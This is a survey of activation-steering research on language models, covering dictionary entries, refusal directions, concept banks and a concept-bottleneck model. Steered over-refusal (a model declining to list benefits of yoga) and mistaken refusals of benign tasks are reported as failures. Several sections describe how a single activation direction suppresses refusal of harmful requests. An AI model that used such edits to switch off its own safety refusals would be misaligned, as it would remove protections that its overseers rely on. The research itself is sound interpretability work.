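The strengths are almost the same because they come mostly from the encoder's offsets, b_enc. Ordinary activations contain a large component that is present regardless of the text, and training sets the offsets to cancel it. A steering vector made by subtracting one average from another lacks this component, so the offsets activate entries by themselves. Making the vector longer doesn't restore the component.

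The encoder also can't output negative strengths. Of the entries that were active on either set of prompts, 51% were stronger on the prompts without corrigibility. The steering vector should therefore lower these entries, but the encoder gives them a strength of zero.

The encoder can even list the wrong entry as part of the vector. Entry 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts, so the vector points away from its direction. Entry 3517 was rarely active on either set of prompts, but its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of entry 14004. The vector therefore points towards the direction of entry 3517, and the encoder lists that entry as part of the vector.

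These errors may explain why earlier attempts gave mixed results. In one attempt cited by Mayne and colleagues, removing apparently irrelevant entries sometimes improved steering. In another, rebuilt vectors were much worse at making a model translate from English to Spanish.

They suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting one list from the other. This gives the encoder the kind of input it was trained on and allows negative strengths, but using the dictionary twice may add more error. The method is also limited by the dictionary, which splits some concepts, combines others and misses some.

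*Disentangling Steering Vectors* pairs each positive activation with a similar negative one and trains a small sparse autoencoder only on the differences, rather than using a general dictionary. It labels each resulting direction by steering with it and having a language model describe how the answers change, so the labels describe the direction's effect rather than the texts that activate it.

One test used a vector for unsafe answers, computed by subtracting activations on safe answers from those on unsafe ones. This vector contained components related to rejecting requests, and removing them from it changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

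### What the leading axes leave out

A few axes can explain most of the variance among a set of directions without distinguishing each direction from the others. Suppose that 100 trait vectors each have three units along a warm–cold axis, half of them towards warm and half towards cold, plus one unit in a direction of their own. The warm–cold axis explains about 90% of the variance. But all 50 warm traits have the same position on it, so a user needs the directions that explain the other 10% to choose "generous" over "cheerful".

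The first two axes of Claude's emotion vectors, which correspond to pleasantness and intensity, explain 41% of the variance. Two emotions that are equally pleasant and equally intense differ only in the remaining 59%.

The directions of highest variance can also be the wrong ones for a given behaviour. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) compares directions fitted to scores on five personality traits with the directions of highest variance in the same activations. The two sets were almost orthogonal, so the largest variation in the activations had little to do with the traits.

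Du and colleagues tested whether the directions outside the shared sentiment axis are useful. For each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained), they subtracted the average activation over all four tones from the average for that tone, then projected out the sentiment direction. They then asked a Llama model to write a sentence in one tone while steering it towards another.

A second language model compared sentences steered towards the target tone with unsteered sentences and with sentences steered along a random direction or towards a wrong tone. It judged the correctly steered sentence closer to the target tone in 93% of 608 comparisons. The correctly steered sentences kept the positive or negative outcome requested in the prompt in 150 of 152 cases.

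The four tones' differences from their average span at most three dimensions. Sentiment needs one more, for a total of at most four, far fewer than the model has. Du and colleagues didn't steer tone and sentiment at the same time, and they note that earlier attempts to combine steering vectors for several behaviours could be ineffective.

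## Refusal: how many directions one behaviour needs

Chat models refuse some requests, mostly because their developers trained them not to help with anything harmful. Researchers have counted the directions that control refusal more carefully than those for any other behaviour. Any one of many different directions is enough to control refusal of harmful requests. Choosing how a model refuses takes more than one, and nobody yet knows how many directions control a refusal that the prompt itself requires.

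### One direction for harmful requests

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a "refusal direction", a difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests that controls refusal. Adding it made the models decline harmless requests. For example, a steered Gemma model declined to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. One direction was also enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests.

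Inducing refusal shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but the model might normally produce it in some other way. Suppressing refusal shows that the model ordinarily relies on something the direction captures.

Arditi and colleagues describe their finding as an existence proof that each model has at least one such direction, so there may be others. They also leave open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

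*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Pushing along either direction can make the model refuse more often, but the two had opposite effects in a task designed to tell them apart. Someone who wants to change the model's judgement of harm separately from its willingness to answer therefore needs both directions.

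### Many directions that work

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They looked for sets of N orthogonal vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every mixture

r = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N, with every a_i at least zero

both induces and suppresses refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. The cones in the argument about non-negative strengths contained everything a dictionary could express, whereas every direction in this kind of cone has the same effect on behaviour.

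Researchers found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the cones grew, some of the directions inside them controlled refusal less well, and this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller Qwen models. In Gemma-2-2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

Does a four-dimensional cone mean that refusal needs four directions? It doesn't, and a small example shows why. Suppose that an activation has three dimensions and the model refuses whenever its reading along a single readout direction,

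r = (0.577, 0.577, 0.577),

exceeds some threshold. The three coordinate axes are orthogonal to each other, and each has an inner product of 0.577 with r. Moving ten units along any axis raises the reading by 5.77, and every non-negative mixture of the axes raises it too. These directions form a three-dimensional cone, yet the model makes its decision with one readout, and one direction is enough to control it.

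Wider cones require longer pushes. Even in the most favourable arrangement of N orthogonal directions, at least one has an inner product of no more than 1/√N with r, so a push along it must be at least √N times as long to match a push along r itself. That factor is about 2.2 for a five-dimensional cone and 48 for a cone with all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. A push 48 times as long would ruin the text, so a single readout could produce the pattern that Wollschläger and colleagues found, in which control weakens as cones grow.

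Venkatesh and Kurapath's general argument that many vectors steer alike also applies to this example, because adding any vector from the plane at right angles to r makes no difference.

### Are the directions independent?

Wollschläger and colleagues argue that refusal has several mechanisms, not just several directions. They first show that finding orthogonal refusal directions is weak evidence of this. Even when two directions are orthogonal at one layer, editing the activation along one can change how strongly the other appears at later layers, because the layers in between mix them.

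They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing one doesn't change the other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer. Several directions passed this test and still affected refusal, though the effect tended to shrink with each new direction. It took four of them together to exceed the effect of the ordinary difference-of-means direction.

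The directions had a larger effect together than separately, which Wollschläger and colleagues take as evidence that they capture different aspects of refusal. But the coordinate axes in the example would also have a larger effect together, because each accounts for only a third of r's squared length. Editing along one axis also leaves the readings along the other two unchanged, although all three feed into the same decision. Independent directions could therefore still act through a single later mechanism. The search also trained every direction towards the same target responses, which Wollschläger and colleagues list as a limitation because it may have hidden other mechanisms.

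*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides more direct evidence by tracing circuits, the subsets of connections between a model's components that carry the effect of steering. In Gemma-2-2B, about 10% of the connections reproduced 85% of the effect of steering with a difference of means.

They then compared this vector with two trained ones. One came from training on text with the desired behaviour, and the other from training the model to prefer such text to an alternative. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large carried less than 10% of it.

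So in Gemma-2-2B and the Llama model tested the same way, quite different vectors act through much the same connections. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the representationally independent directions, which might use other circuits. Even if they do, one direction is enough to control refusal of harmful requests. Additional mechanisms would matter to someone who wanted to control each one separately.

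### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, for example when a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 groups of prompts, covering harmful requests, professional advice, missing information, missing abilities and mistaken refusals of safe requests. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost orthogonal.

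They added each direction while the model answered 200 prompts, 100 that called for a refusal and 100 benign ones, chosen so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. The table shows results for four of the directions. Each pair of numbers gives the refusal rate on prompts that called for a refusal, then the rate on benign prompts.

| Direction added | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
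|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Request beyond the model's abilities | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Question with no determinate answer | 96% / 93% | 97% / 93% | 97% / 90% |
| Incomplete request | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all work like one control knob, which raises warranted and mistaken refusals together. The results mostly support this, though the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen. Most of the other directions pushed refusal close to 100%, where any differences between them would be hard to see. At weaker strengths, Joad and colleagues still found broadly the same trade-off, though refusals rose more slowly for some of the directions unrelated to safety.

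Directions that are far from parallel can act alike because they share a component. Suppose 11 unit vectors all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other. Each then has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with their average, so a ten-unit push along any of them moves the activation 7.4 units along the shared direction. The rest of the push is different for each vector.

That remainder seems to affect how the model refuses. Steering with the direction for incomplete requests produced replies that expressed confusion, while steering with the hate-speech direction produced moral judgements. Joad and colleagues found the same structure when they compared the sparse autoencoder dictionary entries that were more active on refused prompts. The kinds of refusal shared a small core of entries, and a longer tail of entries was specific to one or a few kinds.

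In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) separated the wording of a refusal from the decision to refuse. Gemma-2-9B already declined to answer their questions about its own instructions, such as its system prompt. Adding the direction for harmful requests raised the frequency of words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while the model still refused over 80% of the time. Random directions gave 1.1 to 2.2. On harmful requests, adding the direction for self-referential questions changed the wording much less. Each result rests on only ten prompts.

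Two kinds of refusal can have much more in common than this. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals due to lack of knowledge with refusals due to safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts, one for each kind of refusal and two answerable versions. Across six models, the two refusal directions had peak cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79.

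The direction halfway between the two therefore had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.95 with each, compared with 0.71 if they had been orthogonal. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, strongly in a Llama model but only slightly in a Gemma one. In one example reply, adding only the part of a direction specific to one kind of refusal changed the stated reason for refusing. Son and colleagues suggest that whether to refuse is determined first, and the reason is determined afterwards, in the model's later layers.

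Under that account, one shared direction controls whether the model refuses, and choosing between two kinds of explanation takes one more. A fixed list of 11 kinds needs at most 11 directions if each kind has its own, far fewer than Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions.

Selective steering can also require more directions. One direction can control how often a model refuses without being able to correct only its mistaken refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied such mistakes in Llama-3.1-8B, such as declining to classify the sentiment of an alarming sentence. The direction for these mistakes varied from task to task. The general refusal direction affected warranted refusals more than mistaken ones, and task-specific steering separated the two better.

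### Measuring the steering dimension

Some studies measure how many dimensions a model's activations vary along, but not how many are needed to control its behaviour. Maskey and colleagues counted the principal components that explain 80% of the variance in activations, and found more for mistaken refusals than for warranted ones. This count includes differences in topic and task that may have no influence on whether the model refuses.

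Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, measured how many dimensions safety training changed in a Llama model's activations. Their measure, the effective rank, is the number of orthogonal directions needed to account for a chosen share of the change. With one training method, it stayed at one in the early layers and rose in later layers. The direction that accounted for the largest share of the change predicted refusal, while smaller ones responded to features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. The effective rank counts the directions that training changed, but a single direction may again be enough to control whether the model refuses.

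In October 2026, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, proposed a definition based on control. Let S(k) be a score for how well k directions control a behaviour. The steering dimension is t if

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k below t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k above t.

In words, control improves up to t directions and then levels off. This must hold for both inducing and suppressing the behaviour, and t directions must control it reliably. Without the reliability requirement, a set of useless directions would qualify once its score levelled off.

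For safety refusals, Wang and colleagues used 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. For refusal in general, they had a language model write refusing and helpful replies to harmless questions, and kept 200 pairs. Each pair gave one difference between activations. They then built subspaces of one, two, three and five directions from the 200 differences in three ways:

- K-means sorts the differences into k clusters and uses the average of each cluster. With one cluster, this is the difference of means.
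- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the k orthogonal directions that account for most of the differences' total squared length.
- Principal component analysis does the same after subtracting the average difference.

Subtracting the average can greatly change the direction found. Suppose the differences are (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 3) and (10, −3). Their average is (10, 0), and SVD returns the direction (1, 0). Principal component analysis first removes the 10 that all four share and returns (0, 1), which is at right angles to the average.

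To induce refusal, Wang and colleagues added a weighted sum of the directions while the model answered 50 harmless questions. They tested suppression on four sets of 50 prompts: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse anything harmful, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless questions with an instruction to refuse everything. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B each responded to every prompt three times.

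A separate language model judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it was coherent. Responses with severe repetition, largely unreadable text or no meaningful answer counted as incoherent. The score S is the share of all responses that are coherent and show the intended behaviour. If 120 of 150 responses are coherent refusals and another 15 are garbled refusals, the score for inducing refusal is 80%, because the garbled ones don't count.

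Safety refusals had a steering dimension of one in both models. A single direction could induce refusal with a nearly maximum score and suppress it on harmful requests, with or without the instruction to refuse them. K-means, SVD and principal component analysis all worked in Qwen, but principal component analysis failed in Llama. Its subtraction of the average may explain this, though Wang and colleagues don't test it.

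Refusal in general gave a different result. In Llama, control levelled off beyond three K-means directions, and even five failed to suppress refusal on any of the four test sets. In Qwen, the directions did change whether the model refused, but suppressing refusal with three or five of them also made the responses less coherent. The safety directions had little effect on general refusal.

### Does the failure come from the behaviour or the method?

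Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal. Their results on Llama suggest that their method is at least partly responsible for this apparent richness. The general-refusal subspaces failed even on harmful requests with no added instruction, where a single safety direction succeeds. The five extracted directions therefore missed a direction that works on that test set.

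A likely reason is that the safety directions came from activations on requests, before the model had answered, while the general ones came from activations at the end of a finished reply. The general directions may therefore capture what a completed refusal looks like rather than what makes the model start one.

The behaviour may still be harder to control. An instruction to refuse everything stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it again at every token. Suppressing the resulting refusals might mean interfering with how the model follows instructions in general. That would fit the loss of coherence in Qwen, which Wang and colleagues think may come from an overlap with more general abilities. Neither set of directions reliably controlled refusal on harmless questions with the instruction, so the method did not overlook a known solution.

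A steering dimension is also easier to bound from above than from below. One successful direction proves that the dimension is at most one, but proving that it exceeds five would require ruling out every set of five directions. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of constructing directions, all of which summarise differences between examples. They didn't train directions for their effect on the output, which can matter a lot, as it did for sentiment in real film reviews.

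The scores are also too imprecise to detect small improvements. With 50 prompts, a score near 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points if the three responses to a prompt tend to agree. This uncertainty doesn't undermine the claim that one direction is enough for safety refusal, because a second direction could add only a little. For refusal under a general instruction, the steering dimension will remain unknown until someone searches directly for the best subspace of each size.

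## Steering hundreds of named concepts: learned dictionaries against fitted directions

Refusal is a single behaviour, but a concept bank covers many concepts, and researchers usually give each one its own direction. The main benchmark of this kind has 500 concepts, fewer than the number of dimensions in the models it tests. Sparse autoencoders supply far larger banks, called learned dictionaries, but the extra entries don't improve steering. Directions fitted to examples usually steer better, unless someone carefully selects and labels the dictionary entries.

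### Five hundred concepts, one direction each

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare ways of steering towards many concepts. They took concept descriptions from a public list of labels for dictionary entries, 500 for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they collected 144 examples. Half were responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary responses from the model they planned to steer.

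They then steered the model while it followed ten everyday instructions, at 14 different strengths. Five instructions served to choose the best strength for each concept, and the other five to score the method. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

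3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is zero if any rating is zero.

In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a Gemma model steered towards "alcohol" correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. In another example, the model was steered towards "China" and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and it wrote about Beijing. That response scored 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, which made its overall score 0 instead of the 1 that an ordinary average would have given.

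The table shows averages over the four sites. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Rank-one fitted direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary entry with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
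| Dictionary entry that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction from a linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For prompting, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept. LoRA trains a small update to the model's weights. The rank-one method, which Wu and colleagues call ReFT-r1, trains a single vector w both to detect the concept and to steer. During training, it adds w to the activations, scaled by the strongest readings along w, and adjusts w to raise the probability of responses that contain the concept.

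A response scores 0 if any of its three ratings is 0, and at least 1 otherwise, because the score is their harmonic mean. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most 16.5% of the responses steered with dictionary entries scored above 0. The limit is 24% for the difference of means and 54% for the rank-one method. So even with the best direction, at least about 46% of responses received a 0 on one or more of the ratings.

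The table also shows how much readout directions and concept directions can differ. The linear classifier detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its directions scored less than half as high on steering. Choosing the dictionary entry that best detected each concept greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score.

### How the bank grows with the list

AxBench tests the quality of the directions, but it can't measure a concept's steering dimension because every fitted method gets exactly one direction per concept. The 500 directions at each site are far fewer than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B or the 3,584 of Gemma-2-9B, so covering these concepts doesn't require more directions than the model has dimensions.

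The results also don't show that 500 separate directions are necessary. The fitted vectors might lie close to a much lower-dimensional subspace, as the role vectors of Lu and colleagues largely did. One could test this by rebuilding all 500 from their top k principal components and rerunning the benchmark for different values of k.

The benchmark also barely measures interference between concepts. The judge checks for one concept at a time, so a direction for "formal" that also made the text more cheerful could still get full marks. Side effects lower the score only if they make the text less fluent or less faithful to the instruction.

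Wu and colleagues also prepared examples for about 16,000 concepts and released a fitted direction for each. That bank is over-complete only because the list of concepts is so long. Adding a concept doesn't require retraining the others, and generating its 144 examples costs less than one cent, at under $0.00006 each.

### Choosing entries by their effect on the output

The low scores for dictionary entries could reflect bad directions or bad labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are partly responsible. An automatic system wrote them from the texts that activate each entry, and they often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. For Gemma-2-2B, the dictionaries also came from the base model, because nobody had released any for the version trained to follow instructions.

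In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that many entries detect something in the input but have little influence on the output. They list the 20 tokens that an entry's decoder vector favours most when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. For the input score, they take the tokens that activate the entry most strongly and calculate the share that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the entry while the model continues the words "In my experience," and measure how probable the highest-ranked token from the list becomes.

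Few dictionary entries had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were mostly in the first half of the network, and high output scores were mostly in the last third. For example, an entry at layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". An entry at layer 22 for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair.

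Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only entries with an output score above a threshold. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Rank-one fitted direction | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Dictionary entries, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Dictionary entries, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
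| Dictionary entries, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their filtered entries with the scores that Wu and colleagues reported. But their unfiltered entries already scored much higher than Wu and colleagues' entries. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, so at layer 31 most of the improvement came from other differences between the two experiments.

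The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose entry failed the test, whereas the other methods' averages cover all 500. This matters to someone who needs every concept on a fixed list. If a filter kept 40% of the concepts with an average score of 0.5, and the rest scored zero, the average over the whole list would be 0.2.

Filtering by output score may not work everywhere. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested it at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same generated responses for every filter and tracking the average score as each filter kept fewer concepts. In the paper's own filter, a language model judges each entry from a description of the texts that activate it and a description of the changes it causes in the output. Measured by the area under the resulting curve, this filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than filtering by output score, which implies that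 filtering by output score did about 6% worse than not filtering at all.

### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the dictionary and replaced its labels. They used posts from 11 forums on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each dictionary entry, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the entry was active and tested how well this share predicted each tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and entries with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of entry and tag.

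They tested the matches at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 entries. On several forums, the average score was about as high as the LoRA score from AxBench, but prompting still did better. The gap between steering and prompting mostly disappeared when they compared only the ratings for including the concept, so prompting's advantage came largely from following the instruction and writing fluently.

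Several parts of the protocol differ from the original benchmark:

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 per site, from automatic labels | The 50 best matches to forum tags |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Edit | Addition | Clamping |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |
| Choice of strength | Five instructions to choose, five to score | Repeated cross-validation |

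The tags also seem to be easier concepts, because prompting scored higher on them than on the automatic labels, so the comparison with the earlier LoRA score is less direct. Jørgensen and Hansen list choosing a separate strength for each entry as another difference, but Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept.

Better selection seems to explain at least part of the improvement. The chosen entries steered better than random ones even when Jørgensen and Hansen scored both sets against their original automatic labels. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. The judge was sometimes too strict. For example, it gave 0 for the concept when a model steered towards "cavalry" wrote about a hungry horse. Jørgensen and Hansen also couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the dictionaries available for it.

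The larger difference is that Wu and colleagues start with a list of concepts and need a direction for every one, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with a dictionary and keep the concepts for which it has a good entry. Even if all 11 forums supplied 50 different matches, that would make 550 usable entries per layer, or about 0.4% of the dictionary's 131,000. The dictionary probably has more useful entries, since this count depends on the forums and on the decision to keep 50 matches, but the number of entries clearly can't be taken as the number of working controls.

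### Building one vector from many entries

A concept may also be spread over several entries. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the entries most strongly correlated with a behaviour aren't reliably the ones that steer it best. Entries whose directions resemble that of a linear classifier for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well. This suggests that using neighbouring entries together can help when a dictionary has split a concept.

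Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, combines 100 dictionary entries into each steering vector. The model had to write a question about a given topic, and the vectors controlled which of seven types it wrote, such as a question about causes, evidence or alternatives. Morise first measured how often each entry is active on examples of each type. An algorithm then added entries one at a time, choosing weights expected to bring the model's pattern of activity closer to the pattern for the target type.

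The table shows how often a second language model recognised the intended type in questions from Gemma-2-9B, steered at layer 31.

| Type of question | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 80% | 97.5% |
| Causes | 100% | 94% |
| Scope | 92.5% | 25.5% |
| Consequences | 96% | 100% |
| Implementation | 100% | 75% |
| Evidence | 99.5% | 91% |
| Alternatives | 94% | 91% |

Steering did better than the prompt on five of the seven types. However, Morise reports steering's best result among the strengths and settings that kept the questions well formed, while the prompt was not adjusted in this way. More than half of steering's average advantage comes from questions about scope, where the prompt did unusually badly.

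This method uses the large dictionary to build seven vectors, one for each of the seven types. Each vector is a weighted sum of 100 dictionary entries, but together the vectors span at most seven dimensions, and a user needs only these seven to choose between the types.

### What a sparse code adds

A larger code may have advantages besides its labels. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, compared a sparse code with a dense one of the same size. They steered the queries in a transformer's attention heads, which are short vectors that determine which tokens each head draws information from. For every head, they trained an autoencoder that expanded each query from 96 numbers to 256 in a Phi model, or from 128 to 512 in a Qwen and a Llama model.

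In their main test, a model had to find a path through a grid with walls. The researchers wanted to steer it towards a short path, a long one or a safe one that kept away from the walls. They averaged the codes for each kind of path, then moved the current code step by step closer to the target average relative to the other two.

The two autoencoders differed only in their penalty. One penalised the sum of the absolute values in the code, which pushes many of them to zero and makes the code sparse. The other penalised the sum of their squares, which mostly makes them smaller and leaves the code dense. Both codes approached the target about equally well, but the distances to the other two averages changed more with the dense code, up to 4.9 times as much as with the sparse one. Since both codes had the same number of entries, the sparse code's smaller changes came from its sparsity, not its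 size.

This drift is a distance inside the code, which may not correspond to a visible change in the output. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also applied the same step-by-step method directly to the queries, without any autoencoder, and this allows a comparison of the finished paths:

| Model | Target | Success, sparse code | Success, original queries | Invalid paths, sparse code | Invalid paths, original queries |
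|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Short | 55.5% | 54.0% | 21.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen | Safe | 15.2% | 14.8% | 20.1% | 23.5% |
| Phi | Short | 38.9% | 38.0% | 54.2% | 54.7% |
| Phi | Safe | 10.4% | 9.4% | 52.3% | 55.0% |
| Llama | Short | 40.4% | 39.9% | 43.0% | 48.0% |
| Llama | Safe | 9.6% | 9.3% | 43.0% | 45.8% |

The sparse code did better in every row, and on long paths too, but its success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points higher. Its advantage in avoiding invalid paths was usually larger. The wide, sparse code therefore made steering somewhat cleaner, but the original coordinates were enough for nearly the same control.

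### Random projections into a wider space

Another method widens the activation without learning any concepts. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, multiply the activation h by a matrix A of random numbers with m rows, where m is larger than d. They then apply a function σ that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones. After computing a difference of means D in this wider space, they steer with

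h′ = A⁺σ⁻¹(σ(Ah) + αD)

where σ⁻¹ undoes σ, and A⁺ is a matrix that recovers h from Ah.

The extra width has no effect by itself, so any benefit must come from σ. Without σ, the difference of means in the wide space is Aμ, where μ is the ordinary difference of means. The edit becomes A⁺(Ah + αAμ) = h + αμ, which is the usual addition.

Applying σ makes the difference of means somewhat sensitive to the spread of the activations, which an ordinary difference of means misses. Suppose one coordinate takes the values −1 and 1 in texts without a property, and −3 and 3 in texts with it, so both means are zero. If σ halves negative numbers, the values become −0.5 and 1 in the first group and −1.5 and 3 in the second. The means are now 0.25 and 0.75, so they differ. The edit also depends on the activation, because undoing σ stretches a change on the negative side.

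Pham and colleagues tested the method on six behaviours, including corrigibility and sycophancy, using 50 multiple-choice questions for each. They compared it with an ordinary difference of means and with a method that steers in the space of a sparse autoencoder, all at layer 22 of Gemma-2-9B. Averaging their results over the six behaviours gives a probability of 0.37 for the answer that shows the behaviour when the model is not steered.

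| Method | Steered to suppress | Steered to induce |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Random projection | 0.14 | 0.62 |

Random projection was much better at suppressing behaviours but no better on average at inducing them. The learned dictionary came last at both. On TruthfulQA, random projection scored about two percentage points higher on the main metric than a method that shifts the average activation. The test set had only about 40 questions, so a single answer could account for most of that difference.

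Making the projection wider didn't keep helping. For the tendency to make things up, the unsteered probability was 0.29:

| Dimensions after projection | Steered to suppress | Steered to induce |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 8,192 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 16,384 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 32,768 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 131,072 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

At 4,096 dimensions, even steering towards the behaviour made the matching answer much less likely, so this setting may have disrupted the model's ability to choose either answer. Steering worked best at 8,192 dimensions and had a weaker effect in much wider spaces. If a wider space helped because it had room for more concepts, we would expect a stronger effect in those spaces.

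### Generating a direction from a description

All these methods prepare a direction for each concept in advance. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stored directions with a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces numbers for use inside another network. The hypernetwork takes a description of the desired change and the steered model's activations, and outputs a steering vector.

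The hypernetwork is meant to avoid two weaknesses of existing banks. A sparse autoencoder produces many directions with little effort per direction, but they may not work or cover the concepts a user wants. Fitted directions are more reliable, but each new one requires more examples and training. The hypernetwork is trained once, on thousands of descriptions. It outperformed the best existing activation-steering methods, even on descriptions it wasn't trained on, and did about as well as prompting.

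*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) includes this method and a related one called FLAS in a broader set of tests. For a given concept, FLAS learns which way to move from each point in activation space, so the edit can change direction along the way instead of being one fixed push.

Such methods can work without storing any concept vectors, however many concepts users name. The hypernetwork is limited by how well it generalises from its training descriptions. Success on unseen descriptions is encouraging for open-ended steering, but it doesn't guarantee a good direction for a concept unlike any of those tested.

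## A language model built around 135,000 concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, built a concept bank into a language model and trained the two together, whereas the banks in the previous sections described already-trained models. The model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096 dimensions. Its bank has 134,928 concept vectors, about 33 for every dimension. People can steer the model with individual entries, so a bank this large is workable. But Guide Labs chose the size in advance and reports no test of a smaller bank, so we can't tell whether steering needs so many entries.

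### Predicting through concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each concept on a list is present, then computes its answer from those estimates. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace the idea to image classifiers from 2020. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used their concept banks to add such a step to a classifier after training.

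A list of named concepts leaves out much of what a model needs to write text. A 2024 design for generative models therefore added a second, unlabelled set. Steerling-8B has 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 "discovered" ones, which it learned without labels, plus a residual for whatever neither set captures.

Steerling-8B is also a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in, most confident first, so it needn't write strictly from left to right. For one masked token, a prediction works like this:

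1. The transformer's 32 layers produce an activation h, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Two small networks turn h into a strength between 0 and 1 for every concept. One handles the labelled concepts and the other the discovered ones.
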